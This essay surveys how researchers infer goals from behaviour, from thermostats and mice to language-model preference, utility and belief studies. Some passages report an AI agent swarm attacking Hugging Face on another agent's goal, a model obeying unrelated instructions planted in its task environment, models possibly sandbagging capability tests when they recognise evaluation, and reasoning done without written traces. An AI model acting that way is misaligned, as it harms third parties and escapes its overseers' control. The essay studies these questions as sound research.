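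The rock scores 0 because it can do only one thing. A thermostat in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half faces the same choice as the mouse. If it always switches the right way, it scores 0.69 per decision, as much as a perfect mouse.

Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 40 squares, where an agent walks along a cliff in gusty wind to reach a goal region. The best policy's score for the true objective fell from 37.8 with the smallest possible region to 18.9 with the largest. When their program could choose the objective that best explained the policy, the score was above 30 in both cases. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the region, so the program could explain it by a narrower goal that is harder to achieve by chance.

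A low score doesn't show that a system has no goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, describes a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every path is equally good, so the mouse scores 0 even though it has a goal. Scheffler's cat raises the same problem, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that a system can have a goal without showing evidence of it.

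### Reversing what an action does

Now suppose the cheese has always been on the left and the mouse has always turned left. The mouse scores 0.69 for getting the cheese, but it may only have a habit of turning left. An experimenter can test this by moving the cheese to the right.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition on this kind of experiment. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition and adds the condition that the system is aware of the change. To test the mouse, the experimenter could install a moving floor that carries it right when it walks left, and left when it walks right. After a few trials, a mouse that wants the cheese should learn to walk away from the smell, whereas one that can only follow smells will keep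 walking towards the cheese and never reach it.

The experimenter could do the same to the thermostat by rewiring the heater to blow cold air. An ordinary thermostat will keep switching the heater on in a cold room and make the room colder, so it isn't an agent. But if the heater had always blown cold air, the engineer would have designed the thermostat to switch the other way. If "would adapt" covers how the thermostat was designed, then its policy does respond to the effects of its actions.

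| | Rock on a beach | Thermostat with a dial | Mouse that can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers from disturbances | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone can move its target | No | Yes | Perhaps, by making it thirsty |
| A goal predicts it better than chance does | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts when its actions have the opposite effect | No | No, once installed | Yes |

A review published with Flint's essay argues that the important difference between an optimizing system and an agent is learning. On this view, an optimizing system steers one world towards an outcome, while an agent can do so in any of a class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. The reviewer also objects that Flint's definition covers bacteria that spread an infection and a climate that warms out of control, dangers that need very different solutions from the ones AI needs.

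MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal definition's procedure for finding agents requires someone to label some variables as mechanisms, such as the rule that links the mouse's steps to its position. The same causal model can be written with or without these labels, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are there. The procedure also gives a yes or no, while their own measure gives a degree. But they concede that their measure covers only the circumstances in which the system was observed. They suggest that changing those circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, may separate true goals from ones that fit the observed behavior by coincidence.

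### The choice of a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that no test can settle whether a system is an agent until someone has made several choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal, and they argue that applying each of these conditions requires a choice.

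The thermostat could be only the box on the wall, or it could include the heater. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system is the source of an action depends on which variables a causal model includes. The thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adaptation, since it turns the heating on and off, but not if its rule has to change, because it always does the same thing at the same temperature.

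Abel and colleagues argue that the goal also depends on a choice. They describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and an observer can say that this is its goal. A rock could likewise have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing these goals as meaningless requires a principle, such as Dennett's usefulness or a preference for simplicity, and they consider the choice of principle arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

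Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or only claim it for later. Another reason is that existing measures leave out other agents. If two mice compete and one walks away from the cheese, the other can't tell whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Accounting for such possibilities soon makes the calculations intractable.

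They don't expect to find goals by looking inside a system either. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, though another way of reading the weights might succeed. They allow that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful if their users state the assumptions.

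### Treating a system as if it had a goal

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) sets out when an observer may describe a system as if it had goals. It represents a goal and a set of beliefs together as an imagined environment with a success signal. The observer may attribute them to a system if no other behaviour would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The system's real surroundings don't affect the test, since the system may be wrong about them.

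They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation. If success is certain whatever happens, for example, all behaviour is optimal. They also prove that some goal and set of beliefs make a system's behaviour the *only* optimal one exactly when the system is deterministic, meaning it never acts at random. If a rock wanted to succeed and believed that the slightest movement would destroy all hope of success, it would have to stay still. The same construction works for the thermostat, or for a mouse that always turns left. It doesn't work for a system that tosses a coin between two actions, because always choosing one of them would be at least as good.

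McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues. If every behaviour is optimal for some goal, being optimal for a goal can't distinguish agents from non-agents. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether the two can be told apart in this way even in principle. One possible reply is that Orseau and colleagues don't treat all goals as equally likely. The goal that fits the rock is just to do exactly what it does, and a description of that goal is no shorter or more useful than a record of the rock's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues agree that attributing such a goal would rarely if ever be useful, and they acknowledge that their framework is limited because it can't yet be used to determine which attributions are better.

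The attributed beliefs have to be updated consistently over time, and they depend on the goal. Suppose a mouse's goal is to find cheese at least once, and that after its first move there is a 90 per cent chance that it has already found some, but it can't tell. If it has, it will find more by going left, and if it hasn't, it will find its first piece by going right. It should go right, because going left finds cheese only if the mouse has already met its goal. An observer can therefore describe it from then on as certain that it hasn't found any cheese, although this is probably false. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs this way, by applying Bayes' rule as if the goal had not yet been met, except for some systems with limited abilities, such as a poor memory.

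### Testing a claim inside a frame

The speed of a passenger walking along a train depends on whether we measure it from the train or from the track, but once we have chosen, we can settle it with a stopwatch. Similarly, a claim about a goal can depend on a choice we make, and we can test it once we have chosen.

If we say the broken thermostat's goal is to set the temperature to 20, nothing it does could count against the claim, because the goal is just its own output. If we say its goal is to keep the room at the temperature on the dial, we can test the claim by turning the dial to 17. The broken thermostat fails this test because nothing changes, while a working one would pass. Once we have chosen a frame, and so a claim to test, the thermostat's behaviour determines whether that claim is true.

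Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, separate the observer's choices from the physical facts. An observer chooses what counts as the agent and which states are good, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. Experiments can in principle test claims about how the agent and its surroundings change over time. The agent is a *good regulator* if there are starting states from which it and its surroundings never leave the good states. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it senses more.

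Even a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing anything, can be interpreted as having beliefs, but the interpretation is trivial because those beliefs never change. A detective's beliefs change with every clue and depend in detail on what the detective has seen and done. Where a system falls between these two depends on its dynamics, so we can learn more about it than whether such an interpretation exists.

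Experiments can also deal with part of Rajcic and Søgaard's problem about the detail of goals. To find out whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, we can swap the piece for another while the mouse isn't looking. We can offer it a lemon to test whether it wants cheese or just something yellow. Each experiment can distinguish only between goals that somebody has thought of, so other possibilities will always remain. That is a reason to report which alternatives an experiment ruled out, and the same reason applies when biologists compare possible objectives in bacteria.

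### The free energy principle

The *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, goes further than any of these tests. In its most general form, it says that anything that persists as a distinct thing behaves as if it were minimizing a quantity called free energy:

free energy = surprise + error

Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability of the system's sensations under a model of its surroundings. Error, which is never negative, measures how far the beliefs encoded in the system's internal states are from those Bayes' rule would give. A mouse can lower its free energy by correcting its beliefs about where the cheese is, or by acting to bring about sensations that the model makes probable, such as being well fed.

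Critics object that a principle that applies to everything that persists can't be used to distinguish a mouse from a rock. Some also dispute the mathematics, which relies on assumptions that many physical systems don't meet. Virgo and colleagues say their theorem came partly from trying to remove some of the approximations and technical assumptions in one version of the principle, but they don't know whether the two are precisely related. McGregor and colleagues note that work on the principle tends to look for a single, privileged set of beliefs for each system, whereas they allow every set that fits the system's behaviour.

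Defenders of the free energy principle reply that it resembles Hamilton's principle in mechanics. Nobody tests Hamilton's principle on its own, but once a physicist specifies the energies of a particular system, it gives equations that experiments can refute. In the same way, a neuroscientist who specifies what a mouse expects to sense, and how its brain represents the cheese, can predict where it will go. If the mouse goes elsewhere, that model of the mouse is wrong, though the general principle survives. The defence is fair, but it means that a correct prediction supports what the neuroscientist specified about the mouse, not the claim that rocks minimize free energy too.

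## Language models: inferring an AI system's goals from what it does

A language model is a program that continues text. At each step it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next *token* (a word or part of one), turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Developers train it on huge amounts of text, then reward the kinds of answers they want. If they also connect it to tools, it can take actions that people can watch, such as running commands or moving a character through a game.

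In some ways a language model is easier to study than a mouse or a shopper. Researchers can give it the same choice thousands of times without it remembering the earlier trials, record the numbers it computes, and retrain it to choose differently. Inferring an AI system's goals also matters in practice. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set out to hack the website Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent and not from any person.

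### As well as its abilities allow

A model that performs a task badly may be unable to do better, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by scoring a model on

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

This is the scale from chance to the maximum that earlier sections used for partial optimization, except that the maximum is now the best this model could achieve, so even a weak model scores 1 if it performs as well as it can.

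In one task, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, so one measurement of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by 0.8 centimetres. Averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error to 0.2 centimetres. Everitt and colleagues tested how well the model can measure by separately asking it to estimate one block's height. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always uses the two blocks that seem tallest.

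With three blocks, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair 16.25. If a model could average 16 at best, given its measuring errors, and its towers average 15.6, it scores 0.6. Comparing it with a perfect builder would give 0.48, because that comparison lowers the score for errors the model can't avoid.

In early 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on this and three other tasks, such as dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Most models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

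The score is accurate only if the model performs as well as it can in the separate task that measures its abilities. If it underperforms there too, the estimate of its abilities is too low and its score is too high. Combining several steps may also be a separate ability, in which case a low score doesn't show that the model is failing to use the abilities it has.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model still pursues a goal after changes that shouldn't matter. The model, gpt-oss-20b, saw a whole grid as text and moved through its walls towards a goal square. On 300 grids, it chose the best move less often as the grids became larger or had more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference, so the model wasn't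 just following a habit such as always going right. It reached the goal from many starting points and in many layouts, which is good evidence of a tendency.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would do so about half the time.

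The model may have a second goal of collecting keys. Alternatively, it may mistakenly expect a door, or it may have learned from descriptions of games that players usually take keys. All three explanations fit these runs, but they predict different behaviour if, for example, the instructions state that the grid has no door.

### Utilities fitted to answers

In these experiments the researchers chose the goal. To look for preferences that nobody assigned, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They used 500 outcomes and 23 models. They then fitted a utility to each outcome on the assumption that it varies randomly around an average:

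P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is the size of its random variation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and the variations are 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose A 84 per cent of the time.

Such a utility function fitted the answers of larger models better, and models from different developers had increasingly similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models develop coherent value systems as they become more capable.

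Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. Nobody could predict random answers more than half the time, so this test has far more power than one based on a few shopping trips. The result supports predictions only about how a model answers this kind of question.

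The predictions become less reliable when a model faces the same question while doing a task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose among 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

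The utilities also imply exchange rates, such as the amount of money valued equally to one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

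Rewording alone had much less effect than changing the context. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B compared countries on qualities such as democracy and beauty. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, and rewording did so in 10 per cent. Changing the randomness of the model's output made a significant difference in 5 per cent, the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. Earlier robustness checks had mostly varied wording and the order of options, so they were unlikely to detect the larger effect of context.

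These results show that a claim about a model's utilities has to state the context. Models could still have preferences, since people also choose differently at work and at home. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a new context changes the model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expects.

One utility function may not be enough even within a single context. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports cycles in models' choices that no single ranking can explain, and proposes that a model draws on several rankings. Imagine that a model uses each of these a third of the time:

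- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose a model picks at random, with equal probability, among three rankings of A, B and C from best to worst: ABC, BCA and CAB. It will choose A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. Its majority choices form a cycle, even though each ranking is consistent. No mixture of rankings can produce all three choices more than two thirds of the time, because any one ranking includes at most two of those preferences. If a model made each choice 90 per cent of the time, the mixture account would be wrong. A mixture can still fit many more patterns than a single ranking can, so a closer fit alone would be weak evidence for it. Mixtures also often predicted choices that the researchers had held back better than a single ranking did, which is stronger evidence.

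### The order of the options

Language models also respond to an option's position in a list. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models two investment portfolios, A and B, described by expected return and risk. When the portfolios were identical, an unbiased model would have chosen each label half the time, but nine of the twelve chose the same label more than 95 per cent of the time on average.

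Buchanan and Foster correct for this by asking each question twice, with the portfolios swapped. Suppose the log-odds of choosing label A are 3 when portfolio X has that label and 1 when portfolio Y has it. The model then chooses the portfolio labelled A 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 73 per cent in the second. An observer who saw only the more frequent choice in each case would find the same contradiction as in the shopper's two baskets. The label's effect is the average of the two log-odds, which is 2. The preference for X is half their difference, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so without the label's effect the model would choose X 73 per cent of the time.

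The correction doesn't solve every problem. Adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both others shouldn't affect the choice between them. Buchanan and Foster's index measures how well a model meets this condition. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4 scored 0.12, a factor of about 15.

These failures matter mostly when two options are close in value. After the correction, all twelve models always ranked a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk above its rival, and most of them almost never chose in cycles. So we have good evidence of how the models rank clearly different portfolios, but the strength of their preferences depends on how the question is asked.

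### Tasks a model has to perform

A model that says it would like a kayak doesn't receive one, so its choice has no consequence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models perform the tasks they chose.

In one experiment, each model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures or writing clues for 20 or 40 crossword answers. When tedious and creative jobs required the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, so an aversion to long answers can't explain the difference. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

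In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The most and least popular types of question were typically over 600 points apart on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, so a model would choose the most popular type over the least popular about 97 per cent of the time. Models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. Such questions scored 310 points lower on average, so a model would choose one over an otherwise similar question only about 14 per cent of the time.

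Wang and colleagues let the models write freely, then had an AI system devise questions that would lead to similar writing. These were the most popular questions, and nearly every model preferred them to questions that people had asked. Wang and colleagues call this "leisure"-seeking. But free writing and choosing a question may both reflect which text a model is most likely to produce, in which case the experiment measured the same disposition twice. Models also preferred well-written questions, so part of the effect may be due to the quality of the AI-written ones.

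Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and their results are evidence that models have such dispositions. The results are weaker evidence that more capable models are more coherent. Across all the models, cycles were rarer in the more capable ones, with a correlation of −0.67 for the questions. When the models with the strongest bias towards one position were excluded, the correlation was −0.60. For a third set of choices, between professional jobs, it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues consider the figures for all the models more representative, since a contradiction is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair, but a model that stops favouring the first option hasn't necessarily acquired more coherent values.

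If a model prefers an outcome, it might also work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and three other language models compared the results without seeing what the sponsor had offered.

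| What the prompt added | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high | An outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do its best | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the appeal improved the work in 25 of them. Without the appeal's results, the lack of difference could mean that the models were already working as well as they could or that the judges couldn't recognize better work. Harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the models did process what the sponsor was offering.

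The models may not have taken the sponsor's offer seriously, and they may have done worse work for harmful causes only because developers train them to avoid such causes. The experiment also can't exclude a very small effect, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the preferred outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6. But the experiment is strong evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a goal, because the function predicts the models' answers to questions about outcomes, yet the models didn't write any better to obtain the outcomes it ranks highest.

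### Recovering a known preference

In most of these studies nobody knows the correct answer, so nobody can tell whether the method found it. Buchanan and Foster created a case in which they did know. They describe an attitude to risk by the utility

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is a portfolio's expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in per cent, and β measures aversion to risk. The log-odds of choosing A over B are κ(V_A − V_B), where κ measures how strongly utility affects the choice. R is 261 for a portfolio with μ = 6 and σ = 15, and 1,700 for one with μ = 10 and σ = 40. The riskier portfolio's expected return is 4 percentage points higher, but its R is 1,439 higher, so a model should prefer the safer one if its β is above 4/1,439, or about 0.0028. The estimates of β for the twelve models ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114, so all of them should be more likely to choose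 the safer portfolio.

Buchanan and Foster then retrained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one to choose as if β were 0.0001 and the other as if β were 0.0045, and tested both on pairs of portfolios that weren't in the training data.

| Installed β | Recovered β | 95% interval implied by the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000081 to 0.000093 |
| 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.00453 to 0.00459 |

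Both installed values lie slightly outside the 95 per cent intervals implied by the standard errors, although the paper reports that they lie inside. The estimates are still off by only 13 and 1.3 per cent, which would change very few choices.

This check is valuable because the method could have failed it. However, the training adjusted the same probabilities that the test measures, on the same kind of question, using the formula that the method assumes. The check therefore shows that the method can recover a preference of the assumed form, but not that it would detect a preference of a different form, or that the retrained model would be equally cautious if it managed an account for a year.

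Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, attempted a harder recovery. They trained models to write less toxic text, using a known reward from a program that detects toxicity, and then tried to infer that reward from the models' writing. Their method compares each text from a trained model with one from the same model before training and assumes that the later text has the higher reward:

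θ · h(later text) ≥ θ · h(earlier text)

Here h is a list of numbers that summarizes a text, and θ is the list of weights to be found. Many lists of weights usually satisfy all the comparisons. Patel and colleagues narrow them down by concentrating on the pairs that the current weights rank wrongly or almost equally, and requiring a clearer difference there.

Training a new model on the inferred reward reduced toxicity nearly as much as training on the true reward did, so the inferred reward is good enough for that purpose. But two rewards that have similar effects in training can still give different scores to texts that the model never produced during training.

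### Weak ability, a false belief or another goal

Levine imagines a drone that delivers pizza using a map that mislabels a motorway as the customer's address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. An observer who assumes that the map is right would conclude that the drone's goal is to put pizza on the road. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards implies that more observations of the drone's behaviour can't determine its goal unless the observer also assumes something about its beliefs and errors. Two papers from October 2026 state such assumptions and estimate each part separately.

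Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied three games in which what is best for one player conflicts with what is best for the group or the environment. A model that contributes to a shared fund may care about the other player, expect a favour in return, or misjudge what the other player will do. Abels and colleagues gave each model a utility with separate weights for its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. They also allowed for several kinds of imperfect decision:

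- giving less weight to later rounds
- looking only one step ahead
- choosing imprecisely between good and bad actions
- repeating the previous action
- occasionally ignoring the values of the actions altogether

Fitting the weights and the errors together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning did. Abels and colleagues also measured the models' preferences with 15 standard tests from economics and psychology, but these preferences did not reliably predict play in the games. Preferences and errors fitted to one game did help somewhat to predict play in the others. This is better evidence of a real preference than a good fit to one game, because the same weights had to predict choices in games with different rules and different best actions.

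The separation of preferences from errors can fail if a model makes a systematic mistake that isn't on the list of errors, or expects the other player to behave differently from what Abels and colleagues assume. The fitted preferences may then reflect that mistake or expectation.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, returned to gpt-oss-20b and a grid with a key and a door. They estimated the model's beliefs with *probes*, which are small programs trained to read facts, such as the character's position, from the numbers inside the model. They estimated how much the model values each position by inverse reinforcement learning. With both estimates they could divide an action's expected shortfall into two parts:

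shortfall = loss from not acting on the belief + loss from uncertainty

For example, an agent may be 70 per cent sure that it is in a place where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth nothing, and 30 per cent sure that it is in a place where the reverse is true. If it goes right, it can expect 0.3. An agent that knew its position could always get 1, so the shortfall is 0.7. Without that knowledge, the best choice is to go left, which has an expected value of 0.7. The agent therefore loses 0.4 by not acting on its belief and 0.3 because it is uncertain.

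Okcu and colleagues compared the model's actions before and after it reasoned in writing, over 3,194 decisions.

| Average loss | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| From not acting on the belief | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| From uncertainty | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total shortfall | 0.681 | 0.582 |

After the model reasoned, its actions fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though the probes could read its position less precisely. The paper describes three failures in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Someone who assumed that the model acts on what it knows would infer the wrong goal from these moves.

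The estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of the model's actions before reasoning and 45 per cent afterwards, while a random guess among the four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time. Some apparent failures to act on a belief may therefore be errors in the estimated values. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

### Equal success with different goals

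Successful behaviour can be as ambiguous as failure. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. According to *No More, No Less* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 73 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.7 70 per cent. An observer might conclude from these scores that both models pursue the user's task about equally well.

The paper also tested whether agents use relevant hints in their surroundings while ignoring unrelated instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 72 per cent on this test, GPT-5.5 scored 23 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9 per cent. GPT-5.5 used the hints more than any other model, but it often finished the task and also followed the unrelated instructions.

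On an ordinary benchmark, an agent that does what the user asks and an agent that follows any instruction it comes across can succeed equally often, so a high score can't distinguish them, however many tasks the benchmark contains. Adding a single instruction unrelated to the user's request can reveal the difference, but someone has to think of trying it. The bounds that Bellot and colleagues proved still apply, so even an observer who has identified the goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a sufficiently different situation.

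Such a test is harder to design for a model that can detect when it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with other goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities, if that served those goals. More tests of the same kind would then produce more good behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often recognize evaluations. They think their own results are less vulnerable to this problem because the models actually had to do the work and the choice researchers would approve of was far from obvious.

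### Changing the goal and looking inside

We can test an inferred goal by deliberately changing the goal and checking whether the estimate changes with it. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues did this in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (2025), using a theory of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The person answering can try to be truthful, to be kind, or to appear to be both. The theory gives each aim a weight and uses a separate number to allow for random variation in the answers.

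Instructing models to be informative or to make the other person feel good shifted the inferred weights in the expected direction, and by more than similar instructions shift people's. This is evidence that the weights reflect the goal in the prompt, but it doesn't show that a model has stable weights of its own when the prompt names no goal.

Evidence from inside a model can rule out explanations that fit its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues trained probes that found a rough map of the grid in the model's internal numbers, including the approximate positions of the character and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the map, the likely cause is a false belief rather than a different goal.

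However, a probe shows only that information is present in the model, and the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its action changes. When Okcu and colleagues replaced part of the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its action usually followed the transplanted text. When they edited the model's internal numbers, they had little control over the action, although probes could read information from those numbers well. The model may therefore rely on the map less than the probe results suggest, or the edits may have missed the place where the model uses it.

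The written reasoning is not a complete record of the decision either. Okcu and colleagues asked the model for an action at many points in its reasoning and found that its preferred action had typically settled about halfway through. When the text also contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled first, typically by more than 500 tokens. The second half of the reasoning may therefore read as deliberation even though the model has already chosen.

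Probes for goals are also harder to train than probes for position, because researchers need training examples in which they already know the answer. They can generate as many examples of position as they want from a grid, but they have no such record of a model's preferences unless someone installed them, as Buchanan and Foster did. Researchers could train a probe on models with installed goals, but they would then have to assume that goals that arise in ordinary training are represented in the same way.

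For now, investigators depend heavily on the text that models write while reasoning. Those who studied the Hugging Face incident relied on this text to learn how the agents had planned the attack. Levine notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.
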